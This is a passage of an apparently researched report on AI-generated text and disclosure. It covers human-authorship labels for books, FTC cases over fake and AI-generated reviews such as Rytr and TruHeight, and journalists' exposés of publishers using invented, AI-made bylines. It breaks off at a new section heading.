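These safeguards address the worry about scammers better than Friedman's worry about established authors. A novelist who let a chatbot write two chapters has little to fear if nobody can prove it. A competing service, Verify My Writing, tests the text instead. It awards a seal to books that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing on the detector Pangram, so it could refuse an honest author whose prose the software misjudges.

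The identity check gives the mark one advantage over an "AI-generated" label, because it shows that a real person has taken responsibility for the claim of authorship. The check does not show that the person had the experiences in the book, since a real author could write a false memoir without AI and certify it.

Labels for human-written books have spread to other countries. The UK's Society of Authors launched its label in March 2026, and by September more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books, according to *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada opened one to its almost 3,000 members in November. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (Entangled Text, 2026).

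So few human authors have applied for the mark that a shopper can't infer anything from its absence. The Guild agrees that books with significant AI-generated text are the ones that should carry a label. An author who says nothing about AI usually isn't liable under US law, but if she prints the "Human Authored" mark on a novel written by a chatbot, she has made a false statement to sell it, and a ban on misrepresentation can apply.

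## What regulators have enforced

The FTC has brought several cases over deceptive reviews since 2024. AI-generated text was central to the case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, but the agency cancelled its settlement with the company a year after making it final. In most of the other cases, companies allegedly relied on employees, relatives, paid reviewers or bots, or misused the opinions of real customers.

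### Sitejabber's checkout surveys

In 2024 the FTC accused Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, of presenting opinions about online checkouts as product reviews. Sitejabber let its clients survey shoppers at the moment of purchase about their experience so far. It published the answers as reviews and counted them in each client's star rating, although the shoppers had not yet received their purchases.

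Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* repeats an example from the complaint. An online furniture seller had 83,153 reviews on Sitejabber, with an average of 4.72 stars. More than 98% of them came from the checkout survey. Without those, the seller would have had 1,443 reviews and an average of 2.19 stars. The survey answers must therefore have averaged about

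(83,153 × 4.72 − 1,443 × 2.19) ÷ 81,710 ≈ 4.76 stars.

The survey respondents were real people and may all have been honest, but their ratings misled readers about what had been rated. Sitejabber explained the ratings only in notes that appeared when a reader hovered over the review count, and the FTC did not consider that clear enough.

The Consumer Review Rule did not cover this conduct, so the FTC relied on Section 5. It alleged that Sitejabber had deceived shoppers and had given its clients the means to deceive them, since the clients could show the inflated ratings on their own websites and in search advertisements. Sitejabber paid nothing, but the settlement prohibits it from misrepresenting that ratings come from customers who have received the product. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, supported the case because he thought the tool served no purpose except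 to deceive consumers, but he took the opposite view of Rytr.

### Rytr's review generator

The FTC announced its complaint against Rytr on 25 September 2024. The company's writing assistant had 43 templates for text such as emails, product descriptions and story plots. One of them, available since April 2021, wrote testimonials and reviews. A user chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried", typed a few keywords and received up to three reviews to copy. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month.

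The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Rytr's software filled reviews with details that users had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr produced a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of "this roofing company near me" and received one whose author claimed to be a roofer and to have employed the company for over two years, both of which the software had invented.

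Some subscribers generated far more reviews than an honest customer could need. The FTC counted 24 who had each produced more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated hundreds of reviews for garage-door companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie, Florida.

The complaint alleged under Section 5 that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive and that its service was unfair. Under the first theory, a supplier can be liable for what its customers do with its product. Under the second, a service is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Both allegations relied on the claim that the template's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake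 reviews.

Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews. The company could keep its other templates. Ferguson and his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak opposed the order.

### When a toolmaker is liable

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the settlement aside with Rytr's agreement. The commission's only remaining members were Ferguson, by then its chairman, and Mark Meador. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. It adds that the ban burdened AI innovation, contrary to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review its past orders.

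The order recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means and instrumentalities of deception, and finds that none of them applied to Rytr.

A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they pass on to consumers. In one older case, a supplier gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to shoppers. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that Rytr had not created deceptive material itself and that, at most, its customers had used the tool to do so. This is debatable, because Rytr's software, not the customer, came up with the detail about the dog's shinier coat. But the customer chose whether to publish the review, and the complaint did not identify any review that had been published.

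A supplier can also be liable if its product is inherently deceptive. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, gives the example of companies that made punch boards for shops' illegal lotteries. He argues that Rytr's template was different because an honest customer could use it for a first draft and then correct any mistakes. He compares it with the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy television programmes illegally. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that selling the recorder did not violate copyright law, because it also had substantial lawful uses.

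Finally, a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use its product to deceive. Ferguson cites a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew that the company was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. The complaint against Rytr came closest to meeting this test, since Rytr's records showed the large numbers of reviews. Ferguson and Meador answered that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews to deceive.

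They rejected the unfairness allegation for similar reasons. The complaint did not show that the template injured consumers or was likely to, and it gave no evidence for dismissing the benefits to honest users.

### Was the tool mainly for fake reviews?

Consumer groups supported the original case. Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024) describes a joint comment with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Consumers League that asked for stronger remedies. The groups wanted companies like Rytr to restrict their software's output when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law. Truth in Advertising described the output at issue in *Rytr* as genuine-sounding but wholly fabricated.

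The FTC's case is stronger than Ferguson's comparisons suggest. He wrote that its theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper and word processors, but none of those products invents details such as two years as a roofing company's customer. A template that turns two words into a paragraph of false details saves an honest reviewer little work, because she has to replace nearly all of them with her own experience, but it saves much more for someone who has no experience to report.

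An honest customer has no use for 10,000 reviews, so the template's heaviest users were very probably misusing it. However, the complaint does not include the total number of users. If there were hundreds of thousands, most may have used the template honestly, even if a few dozen subscribers produced most of the reviews.

The FTC's complaint against Rytr never connected the generated reviews to a deceived shopper, which was its main weakness. The law firm Kelley Drye found this unusual, because the FTC normally pairs a means-and-instrumentalities allegation with one about the underlying deception. The agency may have had material for a narrower case. One subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. If investigators had found those reviews online and shown that Rytr knew about them or had reason to know, the case would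 have resembled the clockmaker's.

No court has ruled on either view. The reversal binds only Rytr, and a future commission could return to the earlier theory. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC has reopened an order on its own initiative only a few times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it rather than cancel it. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) doubts that other AI cases will go the same way, because Rytr was the only one Ferguson had voted against.

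The order also interprets only Section 5. The Consumer Review Rule, which took effect a month after the complaint, bans selling fake reviews, but nobody has tested in court whether selling subscriptions to a review generator counts as that. For now, the FTC puts the responsibility mainly on the business that uses a review to deceive, and a toolmaker runs a serious risk only if it knows or has reason to know about the deception, or sells a tool with no honest use.

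### Growth Cave and the warning letters

In February 2025 the FTC filed the first known case under the Consumer Review Rule, against Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and allegedly made false promises about how much people would earn from them. The FTC's *GrowthCave Complaint* cites the rule alongside a separate rule on business opportunities, a law on credit repair and Section 5. According to DLA Piper, the company had published testimonials by people who did not disclose that they worked for it; the case did not involve invented customers.

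The FTC later obtained a settlement that bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and credit-repair programmes. Growth Cave's joint chief executives must also sell millions of dollars' worth of assets, including a house, to compensate customers. The case was mainly about false promises of income, so it is impossible to say how much of this money relates to the testimonials.

The FTC does not always use the rule when it could. In a later case against Publishing.com, it alleged that employees and family members had written some of the company's positive reviews without disclosing the relationship. The allegation closely resembles the one against Growth Cave, but Advertising Law Updates notes that the FTC relied on Section 5 instead of the rule. Counting only the cases that cite the rule therefore understates how often the agency acts against deceptive reviews.

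On the day it released Rytr from its settlement, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies it suspected of breaking the rule. It published a template of the letter but did not name the companies. The template gives the example of a company that paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and relatives, and that obtained reviews from people who had never used its products. DLA Piper infers from the template's reference to a "multi-office practice group" that at least one recipient may be a law firm or medical practice.

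Each company had five business days to name the person responsible for its review policies and describe what it would change. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule, and they carried no fine. The letter template does not mention AI, though outsiders cannot rule out that some of the ten companies used AI.

### TruHeight's employees and bots

TruHeight is the clearest case so far of a company accused of inventing customers after the rule took effect. It sells supplements that supposedly make children and teenagers grow taller, including a $120 "Max Height Kit". In a complaint announced in April 2026, the FTC alleged that the company's website had contained several thousand five-star reviews that appeared to come from customers but were created by employees. The reviews stayed up until at least November 2024. TruHeight also offered real customers free products and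 discounts for five-star reviews on its own website and on others.

The company also used fake social media profiles, run by bots, to post "software-generated comments" on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Of the cases under the rule, this one comes closest to involving AI-generated text. The FTC did not specify the kind of software, which could have been a language model or a much simpler program that picks from a list of stock phrases.

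The FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials also prohibits buying fake "indicators of social media influence" to misrepresent a business's importance, if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake. The definition covers comments as well as followers and likes, and expressly includes indicators generated by bots. The FTC would have to prove that a commenter's profile did not belong to a real person, but would not have to prove that AI wrote the comment.

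The rule could apply only to conduct from 21 October 2024 onwards, and National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes that the complaint identifies activity after that date. The older reviews fell under Section 5.

TruHeight and its two owners settled. The order imposes a $4 million judgment, but they only have to pay $750,000, in three instalments, because they cannot afford the rest. The FTC made the order final later in 2026. The order's ban on false reviews covers the same three misrepresentations that the rule forbids, so it adds little to what the law already required. But it makes a future breach riskier for the company, because violating a final order can itself lead to civil penalties.

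The case concerned health claims as well as reviews. In a statement printed in the FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026), Ferguson and Meador concentrate on the health claims, which relied on a single company-sponsored study of one of TruHeight's products. The reviews made those claims more persuasive, and some described children who had grown as much as six inches in a year.

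### Premium Home Service

On 11 May 2026 the US Department of Justice, acting on a referral from the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the complaint, the company advertised local repair businesses that did not exist, each with an address near the customer and a local telephone number. It allegedly employed no technicians and looked for an outside contractor only after customers had paid, often failing to find a qualified one.

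The owner, employees and their immediate relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews of these imaginary businesses, and the company bought more reviews. It also used photographs of real people without permission to make the reviewers look authentic, much as a borrowed byline would. A company could now generate such faces with AI, which would avoid misusing real people's photographs but deceive customers just as much.

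The complaint seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Review Rule and a financial privacy law, as well as compensation. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar lawsuit at the same time. States can act under their own consumer laws whatever the FTC decides. Private plaintiffs have also sued under state consumer laws, and National Law Review mentions class actions in Florida, California and Illinois over some of the practices the federal rule prohibits.

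### Digital Forensics and Shein

Two cases from autumn 2026 involve reviews, but it is unclear whether either relies on the rule.

In October a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation at the FTC's request (FTC, 2026). The company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate pictures. It allegedly collected at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026, charging customers between $1,499 and $20,000 for services it did not provide (Smalley, 2026). *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that the FTC accuses the company of "deceptive review practices", but does not describe them or name the rule they allegedly broke.

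On 24 November the FTC sued three companies belonging to the fashion retailer Shein and announced a proposed settlement of $100 million. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), Shein allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, but put reviews with fewer stars through extra screening even if they contained the same words, which delayed or blocked them. It also allegedly suppressed reviews from customers who had returned their purchases, and presented the rest as an accurate picture of what buyers thought.

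One provision of the Consumer Review Rule fits these allegations well. It bars a business from misrepresenting that the reviews on its website are most or all of those it received if it has suppressed some because they were negative. A business may filter reviews by other criteria, such as obscenity, if it applies them equally to positive and negative reviews. Richards mentions the federal rule on shipping times in his account of the case but not the Consumer Review Rule, so the FTC may have relied on Section 5 for the review allegations.

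The Shein case also shows how a shop can mislead buyers without saying anything false. Every published review could have been an honest account from a real customer, so neither an AI label nor a check that each reviewer existed would have helped.

### Refunds and civil penalties

Companies have paid or agreed to pay large sums in these cases, but none of the reported payments is a civil penalty. Compensation returns money to customers who lost it, while a civil penalty punishes the business and can exceed those losses.

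| Company | Year of complaint | Does it cite the Consumer Review Rule? | What the reviews or testimonials hid | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitejabber | 2024 | No | Reviewers had not received the product | Settlement with no payment |
| Rytr | 2024 | No | Software made up the experience, but the FTC identified no published review | Ban, cancelled in 2025 |
| Growth Cave | 2025 | Yes | The speakers worked for the company | Sale of assets to compensate customers |
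| TruHeight | 2026 | Yes | Employees and bots posed as customers | $750,000 of a $4 million judgment |
| Premium Home Service | 2026 | Yes | Insiders and paid reviewers posed as customers | Lawsuit seeking civil penalties |
| Digital Forensics | 2026 | Unclear | Not specified | Temporary court order |
| Shein | 2026 | Unclear | The company had held back negative reviews | Proposed payment of $100 million |

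Shein's $100 million payment is mainly for customers. Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026) describes all of it as consumer redress. Richards explains that the FTC can spend it on refunds or other relief, and that anything left over goes to the US Treasury. The payment also settles allegations about late deliveries, customer service and the origin of Shein's cotton. The company neither admits nor denies the allegations, and a court still has to approve the settlement.

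The $750,000 from TruHeight is also meant for consumers. It equals the rule's maximum penalty of $53,088 for about 14 violations, although the company had posted several thousand fake reviews. The amount is not higher because TruHeight could not pay more, much of its conduct predated the rule, and it chose to settle in the FTC's own administrative process. The FTC would have had to go to federal court to seek civil penalties.

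If Premium Home Service reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how to count violations, which is still an open question.

### False reviewers and missing labels

These cases suggest that authorities punish companies for lying about a reviewer's existence or experience and for concealing relevant facts, but leave missing AI labels alone. TruHeight and Premium Home Service allegedly invented customers, and Sitejabber misrepresented what customers had experienced. Growth Cave hid that its speakers were employees, and Shein held back the opinions of unhappy customers.

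Growth Cave is the most instructive exception because the FTC acted against a failure to disclose. The agency is evidently willing to enforce a duty to disclose when the law specifies what a business must reveal. But the rule does not require businesses to disclose AI use, so the American cases cannot show how regulators would treat a missing label if the law required one.

These cases show why a duty to label AI-written text might be harder to enforce. Investigators can use payroll records to prove that a reviewer worked for a company, and invoices and emails to prove that the company bought reviews. Witnesses and records can also establish that Premium Home Service lacked technicians. To prove that AI wrote an unlabelled text, an authority would usually need evidence beyond detection software, such as the publisher's files or records from the AI service.

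Few other countries provide a better test yet. The EU's duty to label text has applied for only four months, which gives an authority little time to receive a complaint, find out whether anyone competent reviewed the text and hear the publisher's defence. It is unclear whether any authority has opened such a case, or how many member states have an authority ready to do so. South Korea's grace period for fines has not ended, and the CMA's five cases in the UK fall under a law that does not require AI labels.

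China would be the best place to look for enforcement of labelling rules, because its measures are older and broader than the EU's. But those measures leave penalties to other laws, so a regulator that punished a seller for unlabelled text might record it as a different offence. The American cases don't show whether Chinese regulators have punished sellers this way.

None of the reported allegations concerns a publisher that put an invented expert's name on an article, though the practice is common enough to have caused several scandals. Section 5 could apply to such a byline in advertising, but the FTC has so far focused on invented customers and hidden employees. Journalists exposed most of the known cases of invented experts.

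## What journalists found about invented bylines

Reporters exposed invented experts mostly with simple checks. They searched for an author's earlier work, looked for the portrait elsewhere on the web, and contacted the author's supposed employer or university. These checks can show that an author does not exist, but not that AI wrote the articles.

### Sports Illustrated and AdVon

In November 2023 the technology news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One was Drew Ortiz, who supposedly spent almost every weekend camping, hiking or on his parents' farm. Ortiz had no social media accounts and no publishing history outside the magazine, according to an extract on RealClearInvestigations (2023), and his portrait was for sale on a website for AI-generated headshots. When Futurism asked about the authors,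 they disappeared from the magazine's website.

The Arena Group, which published the magazine, told Front Office Sports that it had licensed the reviews from a supplier, AdVon Commerce. AdVon had assured it that people wrote and edited all of them. PBS reported that an unnamed person at the magazine told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content.

Futurism later obtained an internal AdVon training video. According to downes.ca, a manager in the video opens an article called "Best Yoga Mats" by Damon Ward, another of the invented *Sports Illustrated* writers, and the field for the article's source contains "AI". This is good evidence that AdVon put an invented name on AI-generated text at least once, but it does not prove that AI wrote the reviews in *Sports Illustrated*.

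AdVon often used the same invented writer for product guides in several publications. *Meet AdVon, the AI-Powered Content Monster Infecting the Media Industry* quotes Futurism's finding that AdVon's authors had appeared in *Us Weekly*, *Hollywood Life* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Such guides normally earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something.

Just over a week after the first report, the magazine's publisher fired two senior executives, according to On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The timing alone does not show that the reviews were the reason.

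### Brown Brothers Media

In September 2026 Futurism exposed Brown Brothers Media for using invented authors across a network of websites. Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown started the company in the early 2020s with a small group of blogs. According to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company bought more websites as it automated its writing. One was *Space Daily*, a space news site more than thirty years old.

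According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, the Australian brothers set up in Vietnam, where labour was cheaper, and relied on freelancers in South-East Asia before AI could replace them. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) for *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the company dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. The reporters counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders cannot easily check.

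*Space Daily* presented one of its authors, "Dr. Katherine Chen", as a systems engineer who had spent fifteen years designing spacecraft systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It presented another, "Dr. James Whitfield", as an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency (ESA). Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that ESA had no record of employing Whitfield. NASA declined to comment on Chen, but her name did not appear on its website.

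The company confirmed to Futurism that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and said, "That was wrong." It said that in May it had stopped using those names, begun correcting or removing the old articles, and published editorial standards. Tangermann found that it began deleting articles in large numbers only after Futurism started investigating, and that *Space Daily* was still publishing nonsense in September.

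The company was less forthcoming about AI. It admitted, to varying degrees, that AI had assisted its writers, but Futurism concluded that much of the text was entirely AI-generated.

Most of the network's traffic seemed to come from Google, and its articles often filled the top of Google News. Before the investigation came out, Google gave Futurism only a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that this appeared to change afterwards. By 30 September, thirteen days after the exposé, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

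### Clickout Media

Clickout Media, a marketing company also known as Finixio, bought established video game websites and filled them with links to online casinos. The games news site Aftermath spoke to more than two dozen current and former staff over eight months for its article *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI*. One of them, Amber Warnock-Estrada, was uploading her own photograph to the website GamesHub in July 2025 when she found a gallery of portraits that looked AI-generated. Several of the same faces appeared on the site's "Meet the Team" page.

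One GamesHub author, Maelis Hartley, published more than 100 articles about gambling. Her biography listed over ten years of experience, but Aftermath found no sign of her online before July 2025. Her portrait later changed from a long-necked brunette to a woman with cropped hair and different features. Another author, Benny Carter of the website Videogamer, claimed a master's degree in media and communications from Oxford. The university found no record of him and said it had never offered the course.

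Some of the portraits were even easier to trace because of their file names. One contained "Gemini_Generated_Image", and another began with "ChatGPT-Image", followed by the date and time of its creation. The second portrait belonged to Brian Merrygold, whose review of the game *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared on Metacritic, which collects critics' scores. Metacritic deleted the review after readers pointed out signs of AI.

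In February 2026 the trade magazine Press Gazette reported that Clickout's gaming sites had replaced staff with invented writers. Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, checked the writers' text with the AI detector Pangram and their portraits with another detector, IdentifAI. Pangram classed the articles and biography of one writer, Merrygold, as fully AI-generated. Every story on Videogamer, one of the sites, opened with a statement that the site's experts spent hours testing games.

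Ben Touati, in contrast, is a real person. He wrote for several Clickout sites, most recently Esports Insider and The Escapist, and used AI for research but not for finished articles. Clickout withdrew his access on 9 March 2026 and ended his contract later that month. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) reports that when Touati looked at the site on 26 May, he found new articles under his name, published before working hours and containing odd tags that he recognised as traces of AI.

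Touati filed a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, on 2 June. Clickout removed his name, and the articles reappeared under someone else's name. In mid-July, after Press Gazette reported the story, 28 casino articles appeared under his byline on a German site that had been offline. All had been updated between 15 May and 14 July, when he could no longer log in.

Clickout told Press Gazette that it used AI "in tandem with human checks and edits". Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer's byline* that Clickout later denied owning Esports Insider, although several employees said it ran the site. Abu-Fadel's own article has a more honest byline. It credits an AI system called "The Copilot" as author, describes it as a generative AI writer, and names Abu-Fadel as the human editor.

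### Freelancers who deceived editors

Some publishers are themselves deceived. In August 2025 a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard offered the magazine Dispatch an article about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained with human remains. The editor, Jacob Furedi, could not find any such town. Blanchard answered that Gravemont did not advertise itself and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question and quoted a fee of $670.

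Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found Blanchard's work in at least six publications, including Wired and Business Insider. Tobitt could not trace most of the people Blanchard quoted (*Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, 2025). One was a Chicago "digital celebrant" who supposedly conducted weddings inside video games.

Wired had removed its article within weeks of publishing it in May, because Blanchard had asked for payment in an unusual way. The magazine later admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the piece, according to Press Gazette. Business Insider removed two personal essays about two and a half hours after Tobitt asked about them. Nobody has shown who Blanchard was, and the evidence that AI wrote her articles is strong but circumstantial.

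In 2026, a columnist for the *Mississippi Free Press* was exposed as another invented writer after sending an invoice in a different name. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists this among many similar cases.

An impostor can also use a real reporter's name and reputation. In June 2026 *Science* published an article under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelancer, about how the heartbeat affects the brain. The magazine had dealt with the impostor only by email. The real Williams learned of the fraud when editors at several magazines asked her about suspicious pitches, and she posted a warning on LinkedIn. *Science* removed the article about three months after publishing it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*. Pangram's analysis indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and first draft.

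The *Science* article was accurate, so a fact-checker could have approved every sentence and still missed the fraud. With Blanchard's articles, however, an editor who telephoned the people in them would have discovered the problem without asking anything about her.

### Who deceived whom

The named cases differ in whether the author was real and in whether the publisher knew the byline was false.

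| | The publisher used the false byline | A contributor deceived the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Invented byline | Katherine Chen at *Space Daily*; Brian Merrygold at Videogamer | Margaux Blanchard at Wired |
| Borrowed byline | Ben Touati at Esports Insider | Caroline Williams at *Science* |

The Arena Group may have been deceived about the use of AI, since AdVon supplied the reviews and vouched for them. But it could have discovered the false authors as easily as Futurism did, because the invented biographies were on the magazine's own website. According to Poynter, someone involved in producing the content had noticed the biographies and thought them ridiculous.

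The new owners of The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a defunct technology site, revived it with the names of its former writers. 404 Media reported that the owners gave one of those writers, Christina Warren, an AI-generated portrait and put her name on articles she had not written. GamesHub replaced the Australian journalist Meghann O'Neill's name on a 2024 article with that of Peter Morgan, who supposedly joined the site in August 2025.

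*Wired* and *Science* could not have labelled text as AI-written when they believed a person had written it. A disclosure rule aimed at publishers works only if they know how the text was made or have a duty to find out.

### Why a plausible author pays

Websites earn more from advertising when they have more visitors, and a search engine can send them visitors without charging per click. An established website has an advantage in search results because Google already treats it as reputable. A company that buys the site can use this advantage for other subjects, a practice known as parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). The marketer Lars Lofgren told Aftermath that after GamesHub added casino pages, the site ranked better than it had for at least two years. Most of the extra visitors came through gambling searches.

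AI reduces the cost of filling such a site. GamesHub offered Warnock-Estrada $135 for a shift in which she was to write about six stories, or $22.50 each. At that rate, 5,000 articles a month would cost $112,500. If advertisers paid $5 per thousand page views, which is only an assumption, a network with 50 million views would earn

50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $5 = $250,000 a month.

Replacing the writers would then save a sum equal to 45% of the advertising income.

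Affiliate commission can earn a publisher far more per reader than advertising. A casino may pay the referring website a share of what each new customer loses. If the share were 30%, a customer who lost $1,000 would earn the website $300, the same as 60,000 page views at an advertising rate of $5 per 1,000 views. A publisher paid this way needs only a few readers who trust its recommendation enough to follow it.

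An invented expert makes such recommendations more persuasive and costs almost nothing. The evidence on search rankings concerns the reputation of the whole website and does not show that a fictional author improves a site's ranking. Fictional authors are probably useful because they convince people. Merrygold's profile made his review look like a critic's verdict, and Blanchard's earlier bylines helped her persuade the next editor.

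A publisher that uses a real name doesn't have to invent a history for it, since Touati already had published work and readers who might recognise him. Using a real name is also riskier, because the person can notice and object.

Inventing authors has become cheaper. In 2023 AdVon used headshots from a commercial catalogue, where anyone could find them again. The catalogue described the face used for Damon Ward as a "joyful black young-adult male with short black hair and brown eyes". By 2025 the sites linked to Clickout had portraits made with ChatGPT and Gemini, which do not appear in a catalogue. The biographies followed a formula, claiming a long career, an enthusiasm for the subject, and sometimes a degree or a famous employer. GamesHub's invented staff also had new accounts on X, where one "editor" congratulated Hartley on her casino guide.

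How much anyone earned is difficult to establish. Waugh gives Finixio's revenue as £40 million in 2024. Abu-Fadel reports a turnover of £1.97 million in the year to September 2025, with a loss of £1.7 million. The fall may reflect lost search traffic, or the business may have moved to other companies.

Freelance impostors earn much less. Naked Politics, a British website for young people, paid Blanchard £75, and Business Insider reportedly pays about $230 for an essay. These fees would be poor pay for a week of interviews but could attract someone who can produce an article in a few minutes with a chatbot.

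### Remedies outside disclosure law

People whose names are used without permission have legal rights whether or not AI was involved. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary work. In many US states, people can sue a business that uses their name or likeness commercially without permission, though protection for news reporting limits these claims. That protection seems less likely to cover casino guides that earn commission, because they look more like commerce than news.

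Touati is the only person in these cases known to have made a legal claim, and he used data-protection law. The claim quickly got his name removed, but it was back on 28 articles within six weeks. A regulator or court could impose a more lasting order, but a freelancer who has just lost his job may not be able to pursue one.

None of these rights helps against a wholly invented author such as Katherine Chen, because there is no real person to complain about the use of the name. That can change if the invented author has a real person's face. *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes invented cooks who promote recipes online, including an AI-generated imitation of the actress Emily Blunt. Blunt might have a claim over her likeness even if the cook has a different name.

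#### Contracts

A publisher can require suppliers and freelancers to guarantee who wrote a text, and can end the contract or reclaim its money if they lied. The *Los Angeles Times* stopped working with AdVon because it found the work unsatisfactory, not because of a dispute over authorship. A guarantee gives a publisher little protection against a freelancer like Blanchard, whom nobody can identify.

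Contracts can also keep false bylines secret. Clickout offered to pay three GamesHub writers what it owed them if they removed "misleading or inaccurate" public content about the site, including a video in which they described their suspicions. They refused and did not get paid. Insider Gaming reported that staff dismissed in 2026 were believed to have had to sign non-disclosure agreements or risk losing their severance pay.

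#### Press regulators and review sites

In one of these cases, Naked Politics consulted Impress, the British press regulator it belongs to, and took down Blanchard's article because it did not meet the regulator's standards. Membership is voluntary, so this remedy works best with publishers that already want to correct their mistakes.

Metacritic could act without the publisher's cooperation. Its policy is to remove any AI-generated critic's review and cut ties with the publication indefinitely, pending an investigation. Videogamer therefore lost a way to reach readers who had never visited its site.

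#### Search engines

Google's penalties did the most visible damage to these businesses. Its spam policies prohibit mass-producing content mainly to manipulate rankings and using one site's reputation to promote someone else's unrelated material. Google penalised Techopedia, another Clickout site, twice. According to Esports Radar, the redundancies at Esports Insider began after Google imposed a manual penalty on the site. OpenCritic's *Legacy Games Media Site VideoGamer Completely Removed From Google* reports that Videogamer disappeared from Google altogether.

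A search penalty removes the income that makes invented authors worthwhile, and Google can impose one without proving in court that anyone was deceived. But the policies concern manipulation of rankings, not false identity, so an invented expert on a small, carefully written website may break neither policy. Lofgren also points out that when a company buys a site outright, the material may not fit the usual definition of parasite SEO, because it no longer comes from a third party.

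The penalties also hurt honest staff. Touati had not chosen Esports Insider's search tactics, but his manager gave the site's removal from Google as one reason for dismissing him. The site then used his name after he had gone.

Search removal can also hurt investigators. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* that a false claim under US copyright law led Google to remove a Press Gazette article about Clickout from its results.

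### How far case reports can take the evidence

Journalists found invented bylines at publications with large audiences and explained in detail how publishers make and use them. The strongest evidence is a company's own admission or a denial from a supposed employer. Detector scores are weaker evidence, and so is an author's absence from the internet, because some real writers have little online presence.

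The reports cannot show how common invented bylines are, because reporters found them largely through their creators' mistakes. A publisher that renamed its image files, wrote modest biographies and avoided naming famous employers would have passed many of the same checks. Reporters also hear more about some industries than others. Dismissed games journalists have press contacts and a reason to talk, while an online shop that has never employed a writer has no former writers to expose it.

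Counting websites also does not show what share of the articles people read have an invented author. For example, Wired's Kate Knibbs found one entrepreneur in Serbia who ran more than 2,000 revived sites, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. To estimate that share, researchers would have to choose a sample of pages before knowing anything about their authors, then check every byline, including those that look ordinary.

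## How much AI text is disclosed, and how readers react without a label

Since 2025, several research teams have looked for AI-generated text in systematic samples, which journalists' case reports lack. All of the teams relied on detection software. None looked for invented authors, and few checked whether publishers had disclosed their use of AI.

### American newspapers

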